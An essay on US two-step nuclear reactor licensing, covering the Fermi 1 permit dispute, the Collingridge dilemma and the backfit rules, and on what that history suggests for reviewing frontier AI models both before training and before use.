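# Two-Step Nuclear Reactor Licensing as a Precedent for Approving Frontier AI in Stages

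## The two permissions a US reactor needs, and the problem they answer

Under two-step licensing, the United States decides whether a company may build a nuclear power plant and, years later, whether it may run the plant. The company first applies for a construction permit based on a preliminary design. During construction, it applies for an operating license, which it needs before it can load fuel. The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) lists only two domestic power reactors that were not licensed this way, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. They used a combined license, which the government introduced in 1989 to approve construction and operation together.

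The procedure now interests people outside the nuclear industry because some proposals for governing AI would have a regulator review the most capable models twice, before a developer trains them and again before anyone uses them. Reactor licensing offers about seventy years of experience with two-step review.

### Who grants the licenses, and what each one allows

The NRC's *Power reactor* defines a power reactor as one designed to produce heat for generating electricity, as distinct from one used for research. A controlled chain reaction in the fuel produces the heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine. Loading the fuel is the natural point for a regulator to require a separate approval, because until then even a finished plant holds very little that could hurt people nearby. Once the reactor has run, its core contains intensely radioactive material that the plant has to keep cool and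 contained for years.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced it in 1975. Congress set the order of the two steps in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the provision now in the U.S. Code as *Construction permits and operating licenses*, the Commission first grants an acceptable applicant a construction permit. The AEC wrote the detailed rules in 1956 as Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and people in the industry still call the two-step route "Part 50".

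A construction permit lets the holder build a reactor but not operate it. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a private company's permit to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. To get a permit, the applicant submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which is its safety case at this stage, and an assessment of the plant's environmental effects.

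The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes what happened next under the rules in force in 2020. Staff checked that the application contained enough information to review, and met the public near the site. They then examined the site (its geology, weather, water and surrounding population), the design, the plant's expected response to hypothetical accidents, the applicant's technical qualifications and the emergency plans. A separate group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, did its own review and reported to the five commissioners. The law required a public hearing before the NRC could issue the permit. A board of one lawyer and two technically qualified members conducted the hearing, and members of the public could send the board statements or petition to join the case as full parties.

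This procedure is extensive, even though the reactor's design may exist only in outline. The National Academies say the construction permit involves a careful examination of the site but only a general description of the reactor.

The operating license lets the company load fuel and run the plant. During construction, the company completes the final design and its operating plans, and describes them in a final safety analysis report. According to *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, an older NRC brochure, that report covers the finished design, the plant's operating limits, its anticipated response to accidents and the emergency plans. Staff and the advisory committee then review the case again. This time a hearing takes place only if someone whose interests the license might affect asks for one. The standard of proof is "reasonable assurance", meaning that the regulator must have good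 grounds for thinking that the plant will never endanger the public, but need not be certain.

A combined license covers both construction and operation, with conditions on operation. The NRC created it in 1989 under a new set of rules, Part 52, as an alternative to Part 50. Before construction, the applicant has to supply essentially the same information that Part 50 requires only for the operating license, and in return the NRC settles most questions at the start. The license also lists the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) that the plant must meet before the company loads fuel. This checkpoint between construction and operation is much narrower than the one under Part 50. The NRC checks whether the company built the plant that the license describes, and a member of the public who wants a hearing at that point has to show that the plant does not or will not meet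 the criteria.

The NRC is changing its rules as of 2026 but has kept these three licenses so far. In March the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, an optional third route that applicants can use for any type of reactor. It reuses the construction permit, the operating license and the combined license, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). In July the NRC (2026) proposed a much wider rewrite of its licensing rules. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, one provision would let developers start on parts of a plant that do not matter for safety before they hold a construction permit or a combined license.

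### The Collingridge dilemma

The AEC's reasons for approving the same plant twice were specific to the 1950s, but the problem behind them is general. The best-known statement of that problem is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology.

Collingridge set out two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects. People must know that it has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. These conditions tend to hold at different times. In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he writes that in a technology's early stages, when it can be controlled, "not enough can be known about its harmful ..." to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

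Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problem of leaded gasoline. By the time anyone could see the harm, the car was very hard to change. Collingridge called the early difficulty the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later one the "control horn".

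A technology becomes hard to control mostly because of what he called entrenchment. Other technologies grow up around a successful one and come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson puts more weight on politics, arguing that by the time the risks are clear, there are groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to forecast better, so he argued that society should prefer "corrigible" decisions, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. Genus and Stirling explain that he marked down nuclear power and other technologies by this measure because they had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a dependence on specialized infrastructure. He also held that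 people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small increments, which comes close to advising against building large reactors.

Two-step licensing is a less drastic answer. It predates Collingridge's book by a quarter of a century, but it deals with the same problem on the scale of a single plant. A reactor is too big to build by trial and error, but a regulator can divide the permission into two steps. At the construction permit stage, the regulator knows the site well and the design roughly, and it gives permission only to build. It withholds permission to operate until the design is final and inspectors can look at the actual pipes and concrete. This order makes some sense. The location gets the closest look at the start because it is the one feature of a plant that nobody can correct afterwards. The details of much of the equipment can wait because they can still change, at least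 in principle.

The company also benefits, since it can begin building before it has assembled all the technical material for an operating license. But the National Academies warn that decisions at the operating license stage may force extensive retrofits on a nearly complete reactor. In Collingridge's terms, the control cost of an early mistake rises throughout construction and is close to its highest when the regulator finally has the information to spot the mistake.

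A combined license addresses the dilemma by requiring the applicant to do most of the design work before construction, which produces the knowledge earlier and should leave less to correct later. But the National Academies note that such a license tends to freeze the design early, so when problems emerge during construction, the company may need approval for each change, which adds delay and expense.

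Collingridge's argument applies only partly to reactor licensing. He was concerned with a whole technology's effects on society, which may take decades to appear. Between issuing a construction permit and an operating license, the regulator learns about one plant and whatever has happened at other plants in the meantime, but not whether a country was wise to rely on nuclear power.

It also matters how ignorant the regulator is at the outset. Croy objects that Collingridge treated ignorance as nearly total, when most technologies allow some reliable prediction. The consequences of the electric car in 1990, for instance, were far easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908. Similarly, a permit for a near copy of a reactor that already runs well seems to involve much less guesswork than a permit for the first of its kind. Croy also objects that keeping a decision easy to correct is expensive,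 and that the expense is only worth it if mistakes are likely to be frequent or severe, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Applied to licensing, this suggests that a later decision is worth its cost when people learn a good deal during construction and can still act on it at a tolerable cost, but mostly repeats the earlier decision when they learn little.

### The stages of a frontier AI model

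A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers usually plan a model, train it, train it further, deploy it internally, and then release it, though their methods differ and they often repeat or overlap stages.

During planning, the developer chooses the model's size, training data and training method, and secures the computing power, typically many thousands of specialized chips. A reviewer could examine those plans, the developer's security arrangements and testing plans, and the record of its earlier models, but could only forecast what the new model will be able to do. The developer then starts the long and costly training run, in which the model learns general patterns from the data. This run produces intermediate versions that a reviewer could test, though they may be a poor guide to the finished model. In further training, the developer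 shapes the model to follow instructions, solve harder problems and refuse some requests. A reviewer could then test something close to the final product, though the results would depend on how hard the testers push it and what tools they let it use.

Internal deployment is the developer's use of its own model, for example in research, before or without public release. It gives a reviewer records of the model's actual work and errors, but only once the model is already in use. A reviewer can see what the public does with the model only after release. By then, if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies.

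A staged regime for AI would require one review before training, like a reactor's construction permit, and a second before use, like its operating license. Use of a reactor begins when fuel is loaded, but a regulator would have to decide whether use of an AI model begins with internal deployment or with release.

### Two questions for the reactor record

The second review of reactors could have controlled what companies built even if the regulator never refused a license. The regulator may have made companies change their plants, or companies may have built more carefully because they knew the review was coming.

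Over roughly five decades, the AEC and the NRC issued 126 operating licenses, according to the NRC brochure, while about 100 other plants entered the licensing process and did not complete it "for various reasons". Some of those reasons may have had nothing to do with the regulator, so these counts alone do not settle the matter.

The good safety record of US reactors doesn't settle whether two-step licensing works either. Parson reports that Collingridge saw civilian nuclear power as the strongest case of his dilemma, but Parson himself counts it among the successes of risk management. The United States has had one large-scale failure of a commercial reactor, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the projected number of deaths from the radiation is zero. Parson attributes this record to redundant safety systems and to the small number of plants, which technically competent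 organizations run. Those advantages might have produced much the same record under a single license. Better evidence comes from what happened to particular plants between the construction permit and the operating license.

Whether the same split would work for frontier AI depends on how much a reviewer could learn between the start of training and the first use of a model. It also depends on whether a regulator could still get a developer to change or shelve a model it has already paid to train.

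## 1954–1966: Permission to build before safety was proved

Until 1954 the federal government had a near monopoly on nuclear technology in the United States. According to the NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962*, officials had restricted commercial uses for Cold War reasons, and by 1954 they decided to allow them for the same reasons. No company had yet run a large nuclear power plant in the country, so the regulator would have to judge designs with no operating record.

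Congress and the AEC dealt with this by requiring some evidence of safety before construction and the rest before operation. How much evidence the AEC needed before allowing construction remained in dispute until 1961, when the Supreme Court ruled on Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit that was by then largely built.

### What the regulator has to find at each step

Section 185 of the Atomic Energy Act, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted at length in its opinion, requires every construction permit to state an earliest and a latest date for finishing the plant. The permit expires if the company misses the latest date, unless the Commission finds good cause to extend that date. When the plant is complete, the company updates its application. If the Commission then finds that the plant has been built and will operate in line with the application, the Act and the Commission's rules,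 and nobody has shown good cause for refusing, it "shall thereupon issue a license". The Commission therefore cannot refuse to license a finished plant that meets these conditions merely because it regrets granting the permit.

Section 185 of the Act does not specify how safe a reactor must appear before construction starts. For operation, section 182 requires the AEC to find that the plant will give the public "adequate protection". The AEC set the standard for construction in a regulation, 10 CFR 50.35. The original version let the agency issue a provisional permit on incomplete information if it had reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that location without undue risk, and that the company would supply the missing information later.

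The AEC afterwards replaced this with a longer list. Under the later version of 50.35(a), part of which FindLaw reproduces, the regulator can issue a permit on an incomplete application if it makes four findings:

- The applicant has described the proposed design, including the main engineering criteria, and has identified the major features that protect the public.
- The applicant will supply the remaining technical information in the final safety analysis report, and that information can reasonably wait until then.
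- The applicant has described any safety features that still need research and development, and there will be a research program reasonably designed to settle the open questions about them.
- There is reasonable assurance that the program will settle those questions by the latest date for completing construction, and that the company can build and run the plant at the proposed site without undue risk to the public.

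The provision on research is the most permissive of these. It allows a company to start building a plant before anyone has shown that its safety features work, provided that the company has listed the gaps and has a credible plan for closing them in time. This should stop people from forgetting known problems, but it does nothing about problems nobody has thought of. The regulator can also push back the deadline by extending the completion date. The NRC appears to still find the approach useful, since in 2026 it carried these findings almost word for word into its new licensing route, Part 53, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations.

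The preliminary safety analysis report gives the design criteria and a first analysis of how the plant would behave in an accident. It must also list the items that need research, with a schedule for finishing the work. The final safety analysis report gives the results of that research. In the 1950s, documents with other names, such as "hazards summary report", served the same purpose.

Under Section 50.35(b), a construction permit does not count as approval of the safety of any design feature unless the company requests that approval, either in its application or through a later amendment, and the regulator writes it into the permit. A company that does not ask can keep developing its design, but it risks the regulator objecting after the equipment is in place.

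Before a plant can operate, section 50.57(a) requires the regulator to find that construction of that particular plant is substantially complete and matches the permit and the application, and that the plant will operate in line with the application, the Act and the rules. The regulator must also have reasonable assurance that the company can run the plant without endangering the public and will follow the regulations. It checks the company's technical qualifications, its finances (unless it is an electric utility) and its arrangements for insurance and indemnity. It must also find that the license will not harm national security or public health and safety.

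Both stages therefore require "reasonable assurance," but each requires a different amount of proof. In its 1959 decision on Fermi 1, the AEC wrote that the degree of assurance that satisfied it for a provisional permit "would not be the same as we would require" for an operating license. It did not quantify either. The regulator judges before construction whether people will probably solve the remaining problems, and before operation whether they have solved them.

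### The permit for Fermi 1

The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a consortium led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, applied in January 1956 to build Fermi 1 at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. Fermi 1 would be a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Breeder reactors produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The full plant would generate 100 megawatts of electricity.

The main experience with fast breeders came from EBR-I, a small government test reactor in Idaho, and it was discouraging. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the NRC, recounts that part of EBR-I's core melted during an experiment less than six weeks before PRDC applied. The scientists had known that this could happen and had taken precautions, but an operator misunderstood an order and put the control rods in too slowly. PRDC had more reason to worry about EBR-I's positive temperature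 coefficient, which meant that under some conditions the chain reaction sped up as the reactor got hotter. Designers want the opposite, because a reactor that slows down as it heats up partly regulates itself.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, wrote on June 6, 1956 that it knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at the site, but that there was too little information to give assurance that it would be safe. The committee doubted that the research would be far enough along by PRDC's planned startup in 1959 or 1960 unless the AEC expanded its own program, and even then it could not promise an answer. It wanted a clear demonstration that Fermi 1 could not have a positive coefficient as large as EBR-I's. It also wanted more work on whether the containment building would hold after a meltdown, including studies to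 make sure that falling pieces of the core could not come together and restart the chain reaction.

Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who headed the committee's group on fast reactors, told the AEC's staff that the members differed mainly in how confident they were that the proposed experiments would give the assurance they wanted. He put his own confidence at about 95 percent and that of some colleagues as low as 50 percent. In a later letter he raised a different problem, the lack of a prototype. Any new technology brought surprises, he wrote, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety. He saw a prototype chiefly as a way to find these, since experiments and theory could deal with the questions people already knew to ask.

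The staff agreed with the committee about what was unknown but were more hopeful. PRDC had by then promised many of the recommended tests, and the staff thought these and a larger government program would resolve the questions in time. The commissioners voted three to one for the permit on August 1. Harold Vance, who voted for it, acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied on safety. He justified the exception by arguing that waiting could hold up a very important program and that the chances of solving the problems were very good. The permit required PRDC to show, in a complete final report, reasonable assurance that operation would not endanger the public.

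Vance's reasoning fairly summarizes what a two-step system permits, but the AEC was in a poor position to ask people to trust its forecast. It was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and it kept the committee's letter secret. On June 28 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that PRDC had already spent $8 million and that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Thomas Murray, the commissioner who would later vote against the permit, read the letter's conclusions to the same subcommittee while arguing for more research money.

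Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, then asked for the whole letter. The AEC sent it with a request to keep it confidential, and the Joint Committee sent it back. The governor of Michigan asked too, and the AEC refused. Officials argued that advisers would write less candidly if their letters were published, and that the letter would mislead anyone who had not followed the discussions around it. Both arguments had some merit, but the AEC's licensing chief had given PRDC a copy in mid-June. The AEC released the letter in October, two months after it had issued the permit, and conceded that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

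### The reforms of 1957

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee in 1956, responded with a study of the AEC's procedures and then a bill. He wanted Congress to establish the advisory committee by law, require it to review every application for a power or test reactor, and make its reports public. He also wanted the AEC to hold a public hearing on every application. The AEC opposed these changes, mainly because it expected them to cause delay and make the committee's advice blander.

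Anderson got his proposals passed by attaching them to a bill that the AEC and the industry badly wanted. The Price-Anderson bill offered up to $500 million in government indemnity for a reactor accident, on top of private insurance. A General Electric executive had told the Joint Committee that without such a law his company would stop work on a plant in Illinois. The AEC accepted the whole package, and President Eisenhower signed it in September 1957.

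The committee's advice was now public but still not binding. Representative Chet Holifield proposed barring the AEC from issuing a license after an adverse report, but the House rejected this by a wide margin. Under the new law, the commissioners could still have approved Fermi 1 despite the same doubts, but only in public and after a hearing. Anderson had also suggested moving regulation to a separate agency. His committee's study found the arguments against this more persuasive while the industry was young, and the AEC kept both of its roles until 1975.

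### The unions' case

At the end of August 1956, three labor unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit. Mazuzan and Walker point out that the unions also had political motives, since organized labor wanted public bodies to have a larger role in nuclear power. The unions did not oppose the technology itself.

The AEC granted a hearing but refused to suspend the permit, so PRDC kept building while seventeen witnesses testified during 1957. Some testimony showed that knowledge was improving. The physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to PRDC, argued that tests at low power could reveal an instability long before it became dangerous. Manson Benedict, one of the more cautious members of the advisory committee, accepted this in principle but thought PRDC should not run such tests until scientists had identified the cause of EBR-I's trouble. Midway through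 the hearing, the AEC announced a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million in research and other help. The contract did not promise a license, but the unions reasonably asked how the AEC could sign it and still judge the case impartially.

In its final decision, in May 1959, the AEC found reasonable assurance, "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", that PRDC could build and run a reactor of this general type at Lagoona Beach without undue risk. It also acknowledged that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material.

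A federal appeals court set the permit aside in June 1960 by two votes to one. Judge Henry Edgerton held that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation, and that its findings were ambiguous. He added that the AEC needed "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near so many people. Judge Warren Burger, dissenting, thought the AEC needed to be able to proceed step by step when the science was so uncertain, and he refused to believe it would later invent a safety finding to rescue PRDC's investors.

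Edgerton's reading would have made the early decision much like the NRC's decision on a combined license today, but without the developed designs that those applications now contain. It would also have cast doubt on other companies' permits. PRDC obtained a stay, which let it continue building.

In June 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed this ruling by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, for the majority, relied first on the AEC's regulation. It plainly expected the AEC to work from incomplete information before construction, and to judge only a general type of reactor at that point. Brennan thought this was sensible because reactors were changing fast, and engineers might solve tomorrow, perhaps while building the plant, what looked insoluble today. He gave weight to the AEC's own reading of the law. It had followed the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for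 developmental power reactors, and the Joint Committee had never suggested changing it. (Anderson had already objected to this argument in a letter to the government's lawyer, saying that the committee had held back its criticism only because the case was in court.)

Brennan then addressed what he saw as the unions' underlying fear, that the AEC would be unable to ignore PRDC's enormous investment when it made the final decision. He answered that the law did not allow the AEC to consider the investment. PRDC was building at its own risk and had long known that "all its funds may go for naught". The reactor could not operate without a full hazards report, a public report from the advisory committee, a chance for the unions to be heard, and a definite safety finding that they could challenge in court. Even with a license, PRDC would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, each with a public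 hearing.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, dissented. He read section 185 as requiring the AEC to issue a license if the company built what the permit described, so the agency had to decide on safety before construction or not at all. He also thought it was unrealistic to delay that decision. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, the momentum would favor the applicant over the public, both because of the desire to save the investment and because no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant".

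Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry when the Senate debated the Act in 1954. Industry witnesses had warned Congress of the opposite danger, that a company might build a reactor and then not get permission to run it. Congress kept the two steps despite both objections.

### How well the two arguments hold up

Brennan was probably right about the law, and making the company bear the loss also gives it a strong reason to solve the problems early. But he does not really answer Douglas's point. A commissioner who may not cite the money already spent can still find the evidence a little more convincing because of it. Brennan wrote that the Court could not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers, but that is a rule for how judges should treat an agency and is no evidence of how agencies behave under pressure. The AEC's conduct over Fermi 1 gave some grounds for concern.

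The case also suggests that the momentum starts earlier than Douglas supposed. PRDC had spent $8 million and set a groundbreaking date before it had any permit, and construction continued throughout the legal challenge. According to *Fermi*, the NRC's short history of the plant, PRDC filled the main cooling system with sodium in December 1960, six months before the Supreme Court decided whether the AEC had been entitled to let the company build.

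Douglas's alternative would have meant a serious delay, however, because nobody could have made a full safety finding for Fermi 1 in 1956. The project would have had to wait until the research was done. Much of the necessary knowledge was going to come from calculations and the government's test reactors, and building the plant in Michigan would not explain what had gone wrong in Idaho. The permit mostly saved time by letting PRDC build while others looked for the answers, but a nearly finished plant would create pressure to approve it.

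The most cautious members of the advisory committee had favored building a prototype at a remote site first. Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers asked Congress for the same thing in 1957. Neither Brennan nor Douglas considered it, but something like it was possible for other designs. In its decision on a reactor at Piqua, Ohio (NRC, *City of Piqua, Ohio, Power Reactor Project*), the AEC noted that the designers had based their work on a 12-megawatt test reactor that had been running under generally similar conditions since September 1957. A provisional permit seems much easier to defend when a smaller version of the plant already works.

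### The operating license and the fuel melt

The AEC did not rush to let Fermi 1 run. In October 1962 the advisory committee reviewed a request to operate the reactor at no more than 1 megawatt of heat, and it reported to the AEC in *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962). The reactor sustained its first chain reaction in August 1963 and ran at very low power for about two years. PRDC received a license for high power only in December 1965, nine years after the permit and five years after it had put in the sodium. The delay counts a little against Douglas's prediction, though technical trouble could account for some of it. The finished plants that waited for licenses in the 1980s are a better test of the prediction.

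On October 5, 1966, while the operators were slowly raising the power, they noticed signs of trouble. *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi* (Tashimo, 1970) lists control rods that were further out than normal, unusually high temperatures at several fuel assemblies, and a small amount of radioactive fission products where there should have been none. The operators shut the reactor down. Two assemblies had partly melted, about 40 percent of one and 25 percent of the other, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. The NRC reports no abnormal releases to the environment. It took three years and nine months to find the cause, clean up, replace the fuel and restart.

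The cause was a safety feature. The designers had put metal flow guides beneath the core, partly so that molten fuel would spread out if the core melted and be less likely to form a critical mass, which the advisory committee had asked about in 1956. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the designers also covered the guides with a thin zirconium liner to protect them from the heat. A piece of the liner broke off and blocked about 97 percent of the coolant flow to the two assemblies.

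This fits Brooks's warning about trivial details well. PRDC and the AEC had spent years on the dangers they knew about, and a part they added because of one of those dangers caused the melt. The accident supports Douglas much less. The nuclear engineer Touran (2022) dates the zirconium liner to 1959, three years after the permit, so even a full safety finding in 1956 could not have covered it. Insisting on such a finding, however, might well have kept PRDC from building the reactor at all. The liner was in place before the AEC reviewed the plant for operation, and that review did not prevent the accident. Nothing about the accident indicates that the AEC overlooked the liner because PRDC had spent so much money.

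The gradual increase in power probably helped more than either license. Accounts differ on how high the power was when the fault appeared. Touran says about 30 percent of the maximum, the Union of Concerned Scientists says 50 percent, and Tashimo says 31 megawatts of heat. In all three accounts, the fault appeared well below full power, during a test in which the operators were looking for the cause of odd temperatures they had already noticed.

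## 1967–1988: Safety rules that changed during construction

Reactor orders rose sharply in the years after the Supreme Court upheld the permit for Fermi 1. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), reports that utilities were ordering more than 30 reactors a year by 1967. The average capacity of reactors receiving construction permits also rose, from 610 megawatts in 1965 to 1,166 in 1975.

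Utilities still began building reactors long before they finished designing them. Ehrlich reports that only 30 to 35 percent of a reactor's design existed when the regulator reviewed it for a construction permit. The utility designed the rest, and the regulator approved it, during construction. Construction took about five years for plants finished in the early 1970s and about seven and a half for those due around 1980. During those years the regulator kept learning about safety from tests, accidents and operating reactors, and it had to decide how much of what it learned should apply to plants that already had permits.

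### Three sources of new requirements

The first big dispute was about emergency core cooling systems, which flood the core with water if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. In tests on a small model reactor in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped before it reached the core. The AEC issued interim criteria in 1971 and held a national hearing on them from January 1972 into the summer of 1973. The final rule lowered the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel in a calculated accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Ehrlich found that questions about basic reactor design, usually about the reliability of emergency cooling, still delayed 8 of the 24 projects he studied that received permits in the mid-1970s.

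In 1975 a seven-hour fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled critical safety systems, but operators shut the reactor down safely.

The third source was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and interrupted the emergency cooling. The NRC issued no new operating licenses until February 1980, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). It also imposed a long list of requirements on operating plants and those under construction, covering areas such as operator training, instruments and emergency planning.

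The NRC wrote some of these requirements in a hurry. GAO's *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the NRC required instruments showing the water level in the reactor before it knew whether anyone could make them work. By the end of 1983, 21 of the 53 reactors concerned had installed them, but none was using them. The NRC also told utilities in January 1980 to put their emergency centers within a mile of the plant, then in November told them to build more than five miles away. Two utilities had already finished theirs and expected to spend $2 million to $3 million per plant modifying them.

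### From the Browns Ferry fire to half-built plants

The NRC had general design criteria for fire protection before 1975, but it had not specified what utilities had to do to meet them. In 1976 its staff wrote detailed standards and issued them as a "branch technical position", which describes one acceptable way of complying with a regulation. The staff also added them to the Standard Review Plan, its manual for judging applications. Many owners of operating plants agreed to make changes, but some issues remained unsettled at about 20 plants, so the commissioners adopted a formal rule in 1980. It covered only plants that had operating licenses by January 1979.

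Plants still under construction came under the staff's guidance instead. Beaver Valley 2 in Pennsylvania, for example, received its construction permit in May 1974, the year before the fire, and its operating license in August 1987. Its owner was legally bound by the commitments it had made to get the permit. But GAO found that when a utility applied for an operating license, the staff traditionally judged the application by the newest guidance, even if the utility had followed the older guidance. The owner of a half-built plant therefore had to meet fire standards written after construction began. The guidance was not precise about what would be adequate, so in 1985 utilities and staff were still arguing over the measures plant by plant.

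In 1979 Ehrlich expected the new fire rules to cost about $1 million per reactor. Some utilities paid far more. One told GAO that it had built a $65 million building at a three-unit plant to provide another way to shut down the reactors, though the building also met new security and flooding requirements.

### The first backfit rule, and why it had little effect

A backfit is a change to a plant or its design that the regulator requires after granting an approval. The AEC adopted its first rule on backfits, 10 CFR 50.109, in 1970. The agency could require a backfit after issuing a construction permit if it found that the change would provide "substantial, additional protection" needed for public health and safety or national security. Changes that brought a plant into line with its license or existing rules did not have to pass this test.

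The regulator invoked the rule only once, in 1973, when the AEC ordered improvements at Indian Point 1 near New York City. The owner closed the plant instead of making them. The regulator imposed all other backfits less formally. Of the 29 that GAO examined in detail, 7 came from new or revised regulations and 22 from staff documents that were officially only guidance. The NRC's senior staff officer said publicly that the agency had as many as 87 ways of passing new requirements to utilities.

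A utility could reject the guidance and propose an alternative, but it seldom did, because an argument could delay the operating license, and an idle plant usually cost more than the change. Senior NRC officials agreed that this pressure existed and helped the staff get their way. In these negotiations, the money already spent on a nearly finished plant weakened the company's position, whereas Justice Douglas had feared it would weaken the regulator. Both can happen, since a regulator that is very reluctant to refuse a license for a billion-dollar plant may still readily demand another instrument for it.

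The staff did not have to show that a change was worth making, and some were not. Two utilities seeking operating licenses installed monitors for boron, a chemical that helps control the chain reaction, at about $100,000 per plant. The NRC later concluded that the accidents these monitors were meant to detect posed no significant risk to the public. A 1977 guide called for testing emergency diesel generators with frequent starts to full power within ten seconds. This wore the generators out, and an NRC committee concluded in 1983 that the tests were making them less reliable.

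Other backfits dealt with real dangers. Tests in the early 1970s showed that the donut-shaped steam chamber beneath an early type of boiling water reactor might not withstand some accidents, and the NRC required all 25 plants of that design to strengthen the chamber. When the NRC made utilities check the supports that hold pipes in place during an earthquake, the utilities found many that did not match the approved drawings. They often counted the cost of fixing such problems as backfitting, although requiring a plant to match its approved design is not really a change of rules.

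The available cost figures come from utilities and cover older plants that were already running. Owners of 35 of these plants told an NRC task force that they had spent an average of $57.7 million per plant on backfits through 1982, of which only $14.9 million resulted from the Three Mile Island accident. GAO sorted the costs at seven of the plants by purpose. About 35 percent went to complying with existing requirements, 23 percent to correcting flaws in approved designs, and 38 percent to reaching a higher level of safety than the regulator had previously required. GAO had no similar breakdown for plants under construction, where a change might mean tearing out new work but would not expose workers to radiation.

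### The new test and the court case

By the early 1980s, the 1970 rule had drawn criticism for opposite reasons. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island complained that the rule had not made the NRC systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement. The head of an NRC reform task force said that staff had imposed changes that cost consumers billions of dollars and in some cases might have reduced safety.

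A revised rule that took effect in October 1985 required the NRC to find that a backfit would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justified the direct and indirect costs. The NRC had to document this with an analysis of nine factors, including the change in risk to the public, the cost of delaying construction, and any harm to safety from making the plant more complicated. The rule also counted a new staff interpretation of an old regulation as a backfit, which closed the main gap in the 1970 rule.

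The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act never allowed the NRC to consider cost when deciding on backfits. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument but threw out the NRC's backfit rule anyway. Judge Abner Mikva read the Act as setting up two tiers. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public whatever the cost. Once a plant meets that standard, the NRC may require further improvements, and it may weigh their cost.

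The 1985 rule exempted from the cost test some changes needed for adequate protection. But the NRC indicated in its accompanying explanation that the test would apply whenever the agency changed its mind about what adequate protection required. If an accident had shown that the existing minimum was too low, the NRC could have declined to raise it for existing plants because the work was too expensive, which the Act forbids.

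The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld it the next year, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). The version in force in July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting*, keeps the cost test but exempts three kinds of action:

- changes that bring a plant into compliance with its license, the NRC's rules or the owner's written commitments;
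- changes needed for adequate protection;
- decisions that define or redefine what level of protection is adequate.

This rule protects a utility from the day it gets its construction permit if the permit was issued after October 21, 1985. For older permits, a change counts as a backfit only from six months before the NRC formally accepts the operating license application for review. The reform did little for most of the plants whose troubles had prompted it, because many were already running and the rule did not cover most of the construction period for the others.

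The argument continued into 2026, when the NRC proposed raising the threshold for design changes during construction and operation under Parts 52 and 53, according to Power Magazine. A presidential order had directed the agency to set stringent limits on changes during construction.

### Who delayed the plants

The time needed to plan, license and build a reactor grew from six or seven years in the late 1960s to ten or eleven in the late 1970s. Ehrlich asked how much of the delay Congress could remove by reforming licensing. He measured delay as time past a target date, using NRC records and follow-up calls to utilities.

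The 24 projects in his licensing sample took an average of 10 months longer than the NRC's 21-month target to get a construction permit. Safety and environmental questions accounted for about six months of delay and public participation for about six, with some overlap. Delays after the permit were longer. The 84 reactors under construction in August 1977 were an average of 26 months behind schedule, although on average they were only 27 percent complete.

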